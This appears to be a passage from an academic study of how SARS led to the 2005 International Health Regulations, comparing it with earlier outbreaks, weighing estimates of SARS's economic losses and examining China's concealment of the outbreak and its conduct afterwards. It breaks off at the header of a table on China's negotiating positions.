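Several alarming outbreaks preceded SARS in the 1990s. Cholera reached Peru in 1991, India reported plague in 1994, Ebola broke out in Zaire in 1995, and an avian influenza virus killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997. None of these led governments to agree on new rules, and neither did AIDS, which killed far more people than all the others combined. The differences between SARS and these earlier outbreaks may help explain why governments stopped neglecting the revision after 2003.

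### Cholera in Peru

In late January 1991, Peru's health ministry heard of an increase in gastroenteritis in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. Latin America had been free of the disease for more than a century. WHO's *The world health report 2007* gives nearly 400,000 reported cases and more than 4,000 deaths in 16 countries that year. The case count is probably too high, because Peru counted everyone with acute watery diarrhoea as a cholera patient.

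*Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) describes how quickly other countries reacted. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru. Argentina banned Peruvian fish and suspended a football match. The European Community boycotted Peruvian fish within two weeks of the start of the outbreak and later banned all imports from Peru. The United States required cholera tests on all Peruvian food. In April, WHO and CDC pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by imported food, but by then the embargoes had been in place for weeks. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in trade that year, and its tourist industry lost another $150 million. Half the hotels in Cusco closed, although the city had few cases.

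Cholera was one of the three diseases that the 1969 Regulations still covered, so they should have protected Peru. Other governments ignored the Regulations' limits on trade restrictions, and Peru instead appealed for compensation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

### Plague in Surat

On 20 September 1994, a hospital in Surat, in the Indian state of Gujarat, admitted seven patients who seemed to have pneumonia. Two of them died within a day, despite treatment with penicillin. The patients' sputum contained rod-shaped bacteria that looked like plague, but laboratory confirmation would take about a week. Officials declared an outbreak of plague without waiting for the result.

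Television stations soon showed people in cloth masks leaving the city. *Health Communication during SARS* estimates that more than 100,000 fled, while Cash and Narasimhan give a figure of as many as 500,000. To avoid missing anyone, the health authorities defined a case very broadly, and the number of suspected cases rose throughout western India.

Nobody knows how many of these people had plague. Cash and Narasimhan give 876 cases and 52 deaths, WHO gives almost 700 suspected cases and 56 deaths, and *Health Communication during SARS* gives 5,150 reported cases and 56 deaths. A team that WHO sent in October found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no person-to-person spread in India's major cities. An Indian public health institute later reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. *Pneumonic Plague, Northern India, 2002* (Gupta and Sharma, 2007) still gave 1966 as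 the year of India's last laboratory-confirmed case before the 2002 outbreak.

India did more than the Regulations required. It notified WHO, examined departing travellers for symptoms and fumigated cargo at its ports, although the ports had no plague. Under the Regulations, other countries should then have treated an arriving ship or aircraft as healthy unless it carried a person with plague, an unusual number of dead rats or someone from an infected area who had not been quarantined. WHO also asked governments not to restrict trade or travel.

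Many countries restricted trade and travel with India anyway. Within a week, countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Bangladesh closed its border crossings to Indian goods and travellers before laboratories had confirmed any case in western India. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food, Italy embargoed all Indian goods, and Sweden cancelled its textile shipments. Airports abroad held up Indian travellers, and some countries quarantined them or sent them home.

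Less drastic precautions were available. About 2,000 passengers from India landed at New York's Kennedy airport every day. US authorities gave arriving passengers a notice describing the symptoms and urging them to see a doctor if they developed a fever within seven days. According to *Surveillance for pneumonic plague in the United States during an international emergency*, if a passenger turned out to have plague, health officials planned to advise anyone who had sat within two metres to take antibiotics and everyone else on the flight to check their temperature for a week.

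India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season, and its trade deficit more than doubled from the year before. WHO puts the total loss at about $1.7 billion, while Cash and Narasimhan cite estimates of more than $2 billion. That year the United States had 14 confirmed cases of plague and two deaths. Peru and Viet Nam each had more confirmed cases than India in 1993 and 1994, and nobody restricted their trade or travel.

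Other governments could see what reporting had cost India. Cash and Narasimhan predicted that they would "probably be more reluctant to report similar outbreaks in the future". This is plausible but hard to verify, because a successfully hidden outbreak leaves little evidence, and governments had been hiding outbreaks long before 1994. Some later findings fit the prediction. *Concealing Disease*, which analyses how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, finds evidence that some were unwilling to report. *Epidemiology of Cholera in the Philippines* says that fear of sanctions continued to deter accurate cholera reporting there and elsewhere in Asia. But such fears may not have come from Surat. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* that reporting can also benefit a country by bringing vaccines and other medical help.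 Any such help for India in 1994 was small compared with its losses.

### The request of 1995

Even before SARS, the outbreaks of the early 1990s had helped to produce the Assembly's request of May 1995. Without that request, there would have been no proposals waiting in 2003.

The last of these outbreaks was in Kikwit, a city in Zaire, where about 315 people caught Ebola and about 250 died. Sanchez, Ksiazek and colleagues (1995), in *Reemergence of Ebola virus in Africa*, noted that there was no vaccine or effective drug. The disease was terrifying but rare. The country's seven outbreaks over almost 40 years produced 996 known or suspected cases, according to *Ebola virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1976-2014*.

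David Heymann, whose department at WHO was responsible for the revision, recalled in 2009 that the Assembly made its request because of the outbreaks in Surat and Kikwit. In an interview that Davies and colleagues quote, he said the two outbreaks "jammed the switchboards at WHO". His account leaves out some of the preparation. In April 1994, five months before the Surat outbreak, WHO had convened experts to discuss an international effort against new diseases. Its Executive Board endorsed a resolution on such diseases early in 1995, before news of Ebola in Kikwit arrived in May, while the Assembly was meeting. The outbreaks therefore strengthened a case the Secretariat and outside scientists were already making.

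Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates proposed the resolution on the Regulations, and Saudi Arabia and Canada co-sponsored it. Three of these six had stopped importing Indian food a few months earlier, and Canada had warned its citizens about travel to India. India and Peru, which had lost most from other countries' restrictions, were not sponsors. The request therefore came from countries that had worried about importing disease. They may have wanted earlier warning of outbreaks, or clearer guidance on how to respond to them.

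People also drew different lessons from the outbreaks. Ralph Henderson, an assistant director-general of WHO, told the Assembly that the Regulations were a sound basis for dealing with plague but that few people really knew them. Guénaël Rodier, a member of WHO's team in Surat, thought the Regulations were obsolete, particularly because they left out diseases such as Ebola. Heymann remembered mainly that WHO had no good way of getting information out. In a later talk, summarised in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* (Osterhaus, Russell and MacKenzie, 2023), he emphasised that some countries had avoided reporting for fear of sanctions. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, attributes the revision to inconsistent compliance during the outbreaks in Peru, India and Zaire.

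Each of these faults needed a different remedy, but the Assembly could ask for a revision without choosing among the remedies, and it did so without objection. The request required the Director-General to prepare a text that governments remained free to reject. This may be why a few regional outbreaks were enough to produce a mandate in 1995 but not an agreement in the years that followed.

### Avian influenza in Hong Kong, and AIDS

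In 1997 the H5N1 strain of avian influenza infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. According to *Potential zoonotic spillover at the human–animal interface*, these were the first documented human cases. The authorities slaughtered the territory's chickens, more than a million birds, and the human cases stopped. But *Risk for Infection with Highly Pathogenic Influenza A Virus (H5N1) in Chickens* (Kung, Morris and colleagues, 2007) describes repeated outbreaks among poultry in Hong Kong's farms and live markets from that year on.

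Like SARS, this outbreak involved a frightening new respiratory disease that the Regulations did not cover, in a rich city with flights to the rest of the world. WHO also had a draft revision, which it sent out in January 1998. Yet the outbreak does not seem to have helped the revision. It was small and soon over, and the virus did not spread easily between people. The draft also relied on syndrome reporting, which was about to fail its trial. Either problem could explain the lack of progress. Influenza experts also needed the Regulations less than others did, because they had run their own global surveillance since 1948.

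Fidler explains that public health officials responded to AIDS by turning to human rights law instead of the Regulations, partly because coercion and discrimination against infected people made prevention less effective. The UN Security Council adopted a resolution on AIDS in 2000, but governments still did not treat the disease as a reason to finish revising the Regulations.

### SARS compared with the earlier outbreaks

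The loss figures in the table are rough and cover different things. The SARS figure and the lower figures for Peru and India come from WHO's comparison of selected outbreaks between 1990 and 2003, which leaves out the cost of sickness and death. That comparison has no figure for Kikwit, Hong Kong or AIDS.

| Outbreak | Cases and deaths | Estimated losses | Who bore them | Countries infected | Did the Regulations cover it? | Reform that followed |
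|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera, Peru, 1991 | Nearly 400,000 cases and over 4,000 deaths across the region in 1991 | $770 million; up to $1.5 billion with tourism and lost production | Mainly Peru's exporters, fishing industry and hotels | 16 in the first year | Yes | Contributed to the 1995 request for a revision |
| Plague, Surat, 1994 | About 700 to 5,150 reported cases; 52 to 56 deaths | $1.7 billion to over $2 billion | India's exporters and tourist industry | 1 | Yes | Contributed to the 1995 request |
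| Ebola, Kikwit, 1995 | About 315 cases and 250 deaths | No comparable figure | Mainly Zaire | 1 | No | Contributed to the 1995 request |
| Avian influenza, Hong Kong, 1997 | 18 cases and 6 deaths | No comparable figure | Mainly poultry farmers and traders | Hong Kong only | No | None in the Regulations |
| HIV/AIDS, from 1981 | Tens of millions of infections; over 2 million deaths in 2007 alone | No comparable figure | Households and governments worldwide, most heavily in Africa | Almost all | No | Human rights measures and separate programmes |
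| SARS, 2003 | 8,096 cases and 774 deaths | About $30 billion in Asia | Asian economies, and Canada | 29 countries and areas | No | The 2005 Regulations |

Neither the death toll nor the fatality rate explains why SARS led to new rules. Cholera killed more than five times as many people in Latin America in 1991 alone, and AIDS killed far more. SARS killed about one patient in ten, compared with one in three for H5N1 flu in Hong Kong and about four in five for Ebola in Kikwit.

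Economic losses are a better candidate. By WHO's figures, SARS cost Asia about 18 times as much as plague cost India and almost 40 times as much as cholera cost Peru. But in the same comparison, BSE, or mad cow disease, cost the United Kingdom $39 billion between 1990 and 1998, more than the figure for SARS. The United Kingdom was rich and influential, and some of its losses came while the revision was stalled, but they did not restart it. BSE is an imperfect test because it is mainly a disease of cattle, so it fell largely to agricultural and food authorities. Its costs were also spread over nine years and concentrated in one country. Still, it shows that a very expensive outbreak does not necessarily lead governments to reform the health regulations. Losses may have more effect when they hit several countries within a few months.

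SARS threatened rich countries more than cholera did. Cholera spread to more than a dozen countries, but it posed little danger to people with clean water and good sewers. CDC had found fewer than one case per 500,000 returning American travellers over the previous two decades, and no record of any of them infecting others in the United States. Rich countries could protect themselves from cholera without help from Peru. They could not be so confident about SARS, which WHO describes as largely "a disease of prosperous urban centres". It spread most efficiently in sophisticated city hospitals. Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Toronto all had serious outbreaks within a few months of each other, whereas AIDS had reached rich countries slowly.

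Another difference is that the Regulations covered cholera and plague but not SARS. This cannot have been enough to bring about reform, since they did not cover Ebola, H5N1, AIDS or Nipah either. Malaysia's 1999 outbreak of Nipah, then a new virus, produced no agreement, though WHO estimates that it cost $625 million. But coverage may have affected which reform seemed necessary. Peru and India had reported their outbreaks, and much of the harm they suffered came from other governments that broke the rules. To prevent a repeat, importing countries would have had to accept firmer limits on their own restrictions, and governments showed little enthusiasm for that when WHO proposed compulsory arbitration in 1998. With SARS, the obvious fault was that China had kept quiet and the rules had allowed it to. Most governments could support a duty to report because they could easily imagine being harmed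 by another country's silence.

Finally, WHO had workable proposals in 2003, which it had lacked in all of the earlier outbreaks. In 1991 nobody had begun a revision, in 1995 the Assembly could only ask for one, and the 1998 draft turned out to be unworkable.

SARS is the only outbreak in the table that spread quickly among several rich economies, and also the only one that occurred when workable proposals for reform already existed. We cannot tell from this comparison which of the two mattered more, or whether the reform needed both. The effect of the size of the losses is also hard to separate from the effect of the spread among rich economies, because an outbreak in several of them is bound to be expensive. China's concealment and the fear of bioterrorism after the anthrax letters of 2001 also set SARS apart from the earlier outbreaks.

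To separate these causes, we would need a large outbreak confined to poor countries after the proposals were ready, or one that struck several rich countries before then. The first kind had little time to occur, because SARS arrived soon after the main proposals were completed in 2002. Plague did return to India in February 2002, in the Himalayan district of Shimla, and this time laboratories confirmed it. But with only 16 cases and four deaths, the outbreak was too small to show whether a larger one in a poor country would have advanced the negotiations.

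## The economic losses from SARS and whether they moved governments

When the Assembly met in May 2003, governments had only forecasts of what SARS would cost, and the worst of these did not come true. The affected economies had recovered by the time governments began negotiating in November 2004. If economic losses moved governments, it was probably through alarming forecasts at first and fear of another outbreak later.

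### The forecasts of 2003

On 9 May 2003 the Asian Development Bank, a regional lender, forecast that SARS would cost East and Southeast Asia $12 billion if the epidemic lasted one quarter and $27.7 billion if it lasted two, according to SiliconIndia's *SARS could cost Asia $28 B* (2003). In the longer epidemic, Hong Kong's economy would shrink by 1.4 per cent that year instead of growing by 2 per cent, as The Irish Times' *SARS may cost east Asia $28bn* reported. Under the milder forecast in The Philippine Star's *SARS to cut Asean growth to 3.4% in Q2, says ADB* (2003), Hong Kong and Singapore would lose an average of 1.45 percentage points of growth, and mainland China 0.2 points.

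The outbreak ended in early July, so the longer epidemic never happened. The bank later put the cost to East Asia at about $18 billion, according to the US broadcaster VOA. WHO's figure of about $30 billion for Asia is closer to the bank's worst-case estimate from May 2003.

Lee and McKibbin (2004), in *Globalization and disease*, estimated the loss for the whole world. They used a model called G-Cubed, which links national economies through trade and investment. The version of their paper in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) sets out the method. Lee and McKibbin did not add up recorded losses. They started from what financial analysts were observing in China and Hong Kong, and assumed three shocks:

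- Investors demanded an extra 2 percentage points of return.
- Demand for the most exposed services, such as shops, hotels and air travel, fell by 15 per cent.
- The costs of those services rose by 5 per cent.

They halved these shocks because the outbreak lasted about six months, not the year they had first assumed. For other countries, they scaled the shocks down further using a rough index of exposure based on case numbers, tourism, distance from China and similar factors.

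With these assumptions, the model gives a loss in 2003 of 2.63 per cent of GDP for Hong Kong, 1.05 per cent for mainland China, and just under 0.5 per cent each for Taiwan and Singapore. The world total is close to $40 billion. Lee and McKibbin also ran a version in which people expected SARS to return over the following ten years. The world loss in 2003 alone rises to about $54 billion, mainly because investors move their money out of China and Hong Kong. Mainland China's loss more than doubles, to 2.34 per cent of GDP, even though the outbreak is no worse.

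Hai, Zhao and colleagues (2004) made a local estimate for mainland China in *The Short-Term Impact of SARS on the Chinese Economy*. They surveyed the effects on service industries in Beijing on 18 April 2003, near the peak of the outbreak, and predicted that SARS would cost China's tourism industry $16.8 billion by the end of the year. They put the loss to the whole economy at $25.3 billion, almost as much as the Asian Development Bank's worst case for the entire region.

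### Why fear cost more than illness

Dividing $40 billion by WHO's final count of 8,096 cases gives a loss of about $4.9 million per case. Medical care accounts for very little of this. Lee and McKibbin point out that more than 90 per cent of patients recovered fairly quickly, and that fewer than 800 deaths could hardly affect any country's workforce. The figure is an average, and one more patient would not have cost another $4.9 million, because people were reacting to the outbreak as a whole.

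Most of the loss came from healthy people avoiding restaurants, shops and aeroplanes. Investors lost confidence in the affected economies, and Lee and McKibbin think the Chinese government's lack of openness made this worse. Businesses also had to spend more on precautions. The Australian Treasury's *The economic impact of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* describes the outbreak as "a crisis of confidence and a demand shock".

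Siu and Wong (2004) traced this process in Hong Kong in *Economic Impact of SARS*. Visitor numbers fell by 63 per cent between March and April 2003. Hotel occupancy fell from 79 per cent in early March to 18 per cent in early May. Retail sales in April were 15 per cent lower than a year earlier, although supermarkets and video rental shops did more business as people stayed at home.

Meanwhile, Hong Kong's trade in goods continued as usual. Its exports in the second quarter were 12.2 per cent higher than a year before. Most of these goods were made across the border in Guangdong, where the outbreak had begun, but no factories there reported major disruption. Many of the workers lived in hostels run by their employers, which probably kept them away from infection in the surrounding towns.

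These findings fit poorly with one part of Lee and McKibbin's model. In the model, higher costs for service businesses account for 2.37 of Hong Kong's 2.63 points of lost GDP, and lower demand accounts for only 0.06 points. Siu and Wong instead found a collapse in demand and no shock to supply. The model may therefore give a reasonable total for Hong Kong but misidentify the cause.

Spending recovered almost as fast as it had fallen. Hotel occupancy had recovered to 71 per cent by early July, and retail sales were back to their earlier level by the end of that month. Unemployment took longer to improve and was still 8.6 per cent in August, compared with 7.5 per cent in March.

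### What the statistics later showed

Keogh-Brown and Smith (2008), in *The economic impact of SARS*, compared economic forecasts with what happened. They examined national statistics from countries with at least five cases and looked for a dip during the outbreak. Where they found one, they estimated what the figure would have been without SARS, usually from the same months of 2002 and 2004. Among the 15 countries and territories with GDP data, only Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore had a visible dip in GDP. Losses rarely lasted longer than a quarter, and gains of similar size often followed. They concluded that the impact was far smaller than the $30 billion to $100 billion that models had predicted.

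For Hong Kong, however, the model was not far off. Keogh-Brown and Smith put the loss there at $3.7 billion in the first half of 2003, about 2.3 per cent of the territory's 2002 GDP, compared with Lee and McKibbin's figure of 2.63 per cent.

The larger disagreement is over countries that SARS barely reached. Lee and McKibbin's model gives the United States, which had 27 cases at most, a loss of 0.07 per cent of GDP. In an economy of roughly $11 trillion, that is nearly $8 billion, or about a fifth of the world total. Keogh-Brown and Smith would not have detected such a loss, because they often could not distinguish an effect of less than 1 per cent from ordinary variation. National statistics can therefore neither confirm nor rule out a large part of the model's $40 billion estimate.

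CIA's *SARS* (2003) reports the conclusions of a panel of experts in medicine, public health and economics that the agency convened in June 2003. The panel called the losses "modest" and thought they fell mainly on China, Hong Kong and the transport industry. Still, it estimated that second-quarter growth in Hong Kong and Singapore was about 5 percentage points lower than expected before the outbreak, and growth in Taiwan and mainland China probably 1 to 2 points lower. These shocks were severe for the places concerned but brief. Noy and Shields, in *The 2003 Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic*, found that the economic turmoil lasted only a few months.

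### Canada's losses

The Conference Board of Canada's *The Economic Impact of SARS* (2003) put the national loss at C$1.5 billion, or 0.15 per cent of GDP. Toronto accounted for C$950 million of this, or 0.5 per cent of the city's economy. The Board estimated the fall in travel from surveys and from losses reported by hotels and other businesses. It then assumed a small drop in shopping and used a model of Toronto's economy to calculate the effects on other businesses. It also assumed the outbreak would end by the end of May, but the virus was already spreading again in a Toronto hospital. TD Bank forecast a national cost of between C$1.5 billion and C$2.1 billion, according to Investment Executive.

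Later data also show a small national effect. Scotiabank (2020) notes that Canadian air travel fell at an annual rate of 41.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2003, but that GDP growth fell by only 0.6 per cent on the same basis. Consumer confidence hardly changed.

Keogh-Brown and Smith estimate that Canadian hotels and restaurants alone lost about C$5.3 billion, more than three times the Conference Board's estimate for the whole economy. They attribute to SARS the sector's entire shortfall between March and September, compared with the other months of 2003. But the Conference Board expected the war in Iraq, fears of terrorism and Canada's stance on the war to do almost as much damage to travel as SARS. Its lower figure also fits better with the small fall in GDP growth.

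| Estimate | Place | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank, May 2003 | East and Southeast Asia | $12 billion to $27.7 billion | Forecasts for a shorter and a longer epidemic |
| Lee and McKibbin | World | $40 billion; $54 billion if people expected SARS to return | Global model with assumed shocks |
| Hai and colleagues | Mainland China | $25.3 billion | Survey in Beijing during the outbreak |
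| Keogh-Brown and Smith | Hong Kong | $3.7 billion | National statistics |
| CIA | Hong Kong and Singapore | About 5 percentage points of growth in one quarter | Expert panel |
| Conference Board of Canada | Canada | C$1.5 billion, including C$950 million in Toronto | Travel data and a model of the city |

In Canada, the argument over these losses soon turned to WHO. On 23 April 2003, WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Toronto. The SARS Commission, Ontario's public inquiry into the outbreak, found that WHO had not consulted Canada first. Canada's health department sent a formal protest. Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with a group of experts, and WHO withdrew the advisory a week after issuing it.

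The Commission attributes Toronto's loss of C$950 million to the advisory, but the Conference Board's estimate covers the whole outbreak. Many travellers would have stayed away even without WHO's advice. In Hong Kong, Siu and Wong found that air travel fell sharply several days before WHO issued its advisory for the territory on 2 April. The advisories probably made the losses worse, but nobody has separated their effect from that of general fear.

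Canadian officials also thought the outbreak was already fading when WHO issued the advisory, and one expert told the Commission that WHO had no clear criteria and had relied on unconfirmed rumours. The national review, Health Canada's *Learning from SARS* (2003), accepted that WHO had criteria, which included at least 60 probable cases, spread to other countries and spread in the community. But it found, in passages the Commission quotes, that nobody had ever validated them. Of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada, only one was a visitor going home, so keeping visitors away would have prevented few of these cases.

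Some of the trouble began in Canada. The Commission describes poor communication between Ontario and the federal government, which left WHO without good information about the outbreak. The CIA's panel also gave Canada low marks for its "initial indignation".

### What the losers wanted from new rules

The losses gave governments two reasons to change the Regulations. A government whose outbreak had come from abroad would want other governments to report outbreaks sooner. Once the disease was spreading locally, it would also want protection from WHO's advisories and other countries' restrictions. Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto were in both positions within a few weeks.

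Siu and Wong argue that Hong Kong was unprepared because the outside world did not know how serious the outbreak in Guangdong was. In *Speech By Singapore Minister Of State For Health & Transport*, Sadasivan (2003) told the World Health Assembly on 20 May that Singapore's battle with the virus had begun with WHO's alert. He paid tribute to Carlo Urbani, the WHO doctor who had recognised the disease. His praise for early warning implied support for a WHO able to give it, but he did not call for any particular rule.

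Canada's protests are the clearest example of the second concern. Doctors in Singapore also doubted WHO's judgement. The Singapore Medical Association published an article that asked what criteria WHO used to decide that a country was free of local transmission.

The Assembly's resolution of 28 May 2003 partly met both concerns. It accepted WHO's use of unofficial reports but gave member states a say in the criteria for alerts. Five weeks earlier, Canada had complained that WHO had issued an advisory without consultation and on doubtful criteria. The timing suggests a connection, but the resolution does not record which delegations asked for a say in the criteria, and any government that feared a future advisory had reason to support the idea.

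The final Regulations also protected affected governments by letting them present their views to the committee that advises the Director-General on emergencies. If Canada had had this right in April 2003, it could have made its case before the advisory instead of flying to Geneva afterwards. WHO can still issue unwelcome advice, and Canada's experience does not prove that Canadian negotiators secured the right to present views.

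Governments did less about restrictions imposed by other countries. The drafts' limits on such restrictions became weaker after SARS, whereas we would expect firm limits if the losses had been the main influence on the text. One reason may be that much of the harm came from private decisions. Siu and Wong report that many companies banned business travel to infected areas and tourists cancelled their trips. The Regulations bind governments, so even a strict limit on official restrictions would have left most of these losses in place.

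The wish to protect trade and travel also predated SARS. WHO had already named avoiding stigma and unnecessary harm to trade and travel as one of the main challenges in revising the International Health Regulations.

### The size of the losses or their spread

The size of the losses does not explain which governments pushed for reform. Hong Kong lost the most, followed by mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. Hong Kong and Taiwan were not members of WHO and had no vote in the Assembly. Mainland China had a vote, but the new rules were meant to prevent the kind of silence its government had kept. Singapore could not have won over an organisation of 192 members by itself. Six states had sent written comments on the revision before the outbreak, and neither Singapore nor Canada was among them.

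Governments that had lost very little also wanted change. Britain's health secretary, Alan Milburn, told the Assembly on 19 May that recent events showed the need for a stronger WHO (Milburn, 2003). A report from Geneva by The Washington Times (2003) attributed governments' new interest in health as a security issue to the rapid spread of SARS and its effect on travel and tourism. The World Health Assembly's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), a separate resolution on the outbreak, also named the threat to people's livelihoods. Delegates were clearly thinking about economic losses, including delegates whose own countries had avoided them.

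The spread of the losses across rich economies explains governments' support for reform better than their size does. In Canada SARS cost about 0.15 per cent of GDP, which is a weak reason to rewrite international law. But it disrupted a large, wealthy city with good hospitals on the other side of the world from Guangdong, and any government with a busy international airport could imagine the same happening at home. The CIA's panel similarly considered the losses modest but warned that a more serious epidemic could cost far more, and it urged closer monitoring for outbreaks abroad, particularly in China.

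Fear of future losses also fits the timing better. The forecasts of May 2003 may have helped persuade the Assembly to call for the revision to be finished, but they cannot explain why governments kept negotiating until May 2005, long after trade and travel had recovered. Governments that worried about the next outbreak still had a reason to continue.

Price-Smith's economic explanation is therefore most plausible as a claim about the losses governments expected from future outbreaks, because those that had lost most in 2003 did not clearly lead the reform. Even then, it is hard to distinguish from Davies and colleagues' argument that SARS changed standards of conduct, because both predict support from governments that had lost little. Such governments might have feared being next, or they might have come to think that every state ought to report its outbreaks.

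## China's reputation and its change of conduct

If damage to a government's reputation can lead it to accept new rules, China after SARS should be the clearest case. Its officials hid the outbreak for months in 2003, other governments condemned them, and two years later China accepted rules meant to prevent such concealment. Davies and colleagues think China's changing attitude shows the progress of the new standards most clearly. But damage to China's reputation helps explain the 2005 agreement only if China was likely to oppose reform before the outbreak and its change of conduct carried over into the negotiations.

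### China before SARS

In May 2001, the World Health Assembly backed WHO's alert network, which used unofficial reports. According to Davies and colleagues, every member except China gave unreserved support to treating outbreaks as a security threat and to building an international network to contain them.

Chinese law may be one reason for this reluctance. Any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. If WHO listened to Chinese doctors and journalists, it would be relying on people the government could prosecute for talking. Fidler recounts that in 2002 China detained the AIDS activist Wan Yanhai for e-mailing government information about the true scale of the HIV epidemic in Henan province.

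Yet China did not oppose binding health rules in general. *China's position in negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Huang, 2013) dates China's wish to be seen as a responsible power to the 1990s. In 1999 China was one of 59 countries that pledged financial and political support for a tobacco treaty. It was also one of the six states that commented in writing on the health regulations before SARS. China was likely to oppose unofficial reporting, but there is little sign that it opposed the revision as a whole.

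China already cared about its reputation while the revision was stalled, so this concern could not have broken the deadlock by itself. SARS may have mattered because it made secrecy more damaging to that reputation.

### The concealment and the reversal

*The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) describes how the secrecy rules worked in practice. National experts and experts from Guangdong province finished a report on the new disease on 27 January 2003. It was marked top secret, and for three days no provincial health official authorized to open it was available. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most staff were away for the Chinese New Year. Because the report was secret, Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss the outbreak with other provinces or warn Hong Kong.

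On 10 February, WHO's Beijing office received an e-mail about the outbreak from the son of a former employee, and a query appeared on ProMED-mail, an online service for reporting outbreaks. WHO approached the Chinese government the same day. On 11 February, Guangdong officials announced 305 cases, while the government of Guangzhou, the provincial capital, declared the disease under control. On 23 February, the province's propaganda bureau stopped press coverage. Staff at Beijing's military hospitals were told not to talk about SARS in case it disturbed the March meeting of China's national legislature.

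On 2 April WHO advised people not to travel to Guangdong and Hong Kong. China then let a WHO team visit Guangdong, but on 3 April the health minister and the mayor of Beijing told reporters that the city had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, wrote to the media that he knew of at least 60. Two television stations ignored his message, but *Time* magazine published the story on 9 April. The mayor raised his figure only to 37.

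A week later WHO publicly challenged the government. Its representative in China, Henk Bekedam, said at a news conference on 16 April that "the international community does not trust their figures", and a colleague estimated that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases. The Communist Party's leaders met the next day and ordered accurate reporting. On 20 April they dismissed the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. Three days later the authorities disclosed 295 unreported cases in the city.

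China had no legal duty to report the SARS outbreak. The 1969 Regulations did not require it, and Fidler finds no such duty in WHO's constitution or in customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, nevertheless said that China's behaviour had led to deaths in other countries.

### Why China changed course

Premier Wen Jiabao told his cabinet that the epidemic threatened people's health, the country's development and stability, and its "international image". His list includes all the likely motives for China's change of conduct but does not rank them.

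The order of events suggests that lost credibility mattered more than lost trade. WHO's travel advisory of 2 April threatened business in southern China, but on the same day the State Council, China's cabinet, declared SARS under effective control. The government released honest figures for Beijing only after Jiang and WHO had discredited the earlier ones. But the advisory did not yet cover Beijing, and lost credibility also threatened the economy, since the government could expect visitors and investors to stay away for longer if nobody believed its numbers.

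The leaders may also have believed what they said on 2 April. Fidler describes a systematic deception by the Communist Party, whereas *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* gives more weight to lower officials who hid bad news from their superiors. Beijing's city government hid the true situation from the Party leadership until April. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures from the health ministry. The two accounts are compatible, because national rules made outbreaks secret and local officials could use that secrecy to protect their careers. But leaders whose own officials had deceived them had good reason to demand accurate figures, regardless of what foreigners thought.

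They also had to worry about their standing at home. Despite the ban on public discussion, about 41 per cent of urban residents had heard of the disease through unofficial channels. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* calls the epidemic the leadership's worst social and political crisis since the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Foreign criticism made this crisis worse because, as Davies and colleagues point out, citizens judged their governments' handling of SARS largely by what WHO said about it.

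Party records of the April meetings might show which motive mattered most, but they are not public. The next best evidence would come from later cases in which these motives would have led China to act differently. If China cared mainly about its reputation abroad, it should have reported outbreaks even when doing so hurt its exports. If it cared mainly about economic losses, it should have become less open when reporting threatened exports. If it cared mainly about legitimacy at home, it should have improved its own information about outbreaks and tried to regain citizens' trust, whether or not foreigners were watching.

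### Reporting after SARS

China's domestic reforms fit the last of these motives best. Before SARS, a doctor's report had to pass through local and provincial authorities to reach the health ministry, and officials at any stage could delay it. *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19* (Zhou, 2024) reports that in 2004 the government introduced an internet-based system for 37 diseases, which let hospitals report suspected cases directly to the ministry and the national disease control centre. The system gave China's leaders better information but did not oblige them to share it with WHO or the public.

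The government was less willing to let citizens spread information themselves. On 12 May 2003 Wen released regulations that required officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully. The same day, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Police investigated 107 cases of people doing so by phone or online.

Still, China showed signs of greater openness outside health. On 2 May the state news agency reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 people, although China traditionally kept military disasters secret. The accident had nothing to do with foreign complaints about SARS, so the leadership probably disclosed it to regain trust at home.

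Avian influenza is a better test of whether China would report an outbreak when doing so was against its interests. The Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* records that China confirmed a new SARS case on 5 January 2004 and acknowledged infected poultry flocks on 27 January. But in 2006 and 2007 China released information about avian influenza outbreaks from 2003 and 2004, which led analysts to suspect another cover-up.

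Davies and colleagues class China and Thailand as erratic reporters in the early years of the outbreak, while Viet Nam, Laos and Cambodia reported routinely. China and Thailand had large poultry export industries, whereas the other three produced mainly for their own markets. We would expect this pattern if governments became less open when exports were at risk. However, China's earliest human cases were probably mistaken for SARS, so some of its delay may have been an honest error. Davies and colleagues also find that the affected countries' reporting improved over time.

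In January 2006 China hosted a conference in Beijing at which donors pledged about $2 billion to fight avian influenza. This suggests China wanted to be seen as a leader in controlling the disease. But it had much less to lose by hosting donors than by reporting an outbreak that could close export markets, so the conference is weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice for its reputation.

### China in the negotiations

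China took the negotiations of 2004 and 2005 seriously. According to Huang, it sent 12 delegates to the first session, 15 to the second and 17 to the third, while India sent three to each. A large delegation could follow several meetings at once. Huang thinks China had a strong incentive to repair its image. But a government that wanted to weaken the text would also have needed many negotiators, so the positions China took are better evidence of its aims than the size of its delegation.

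| Issue | China's position | Outcome |
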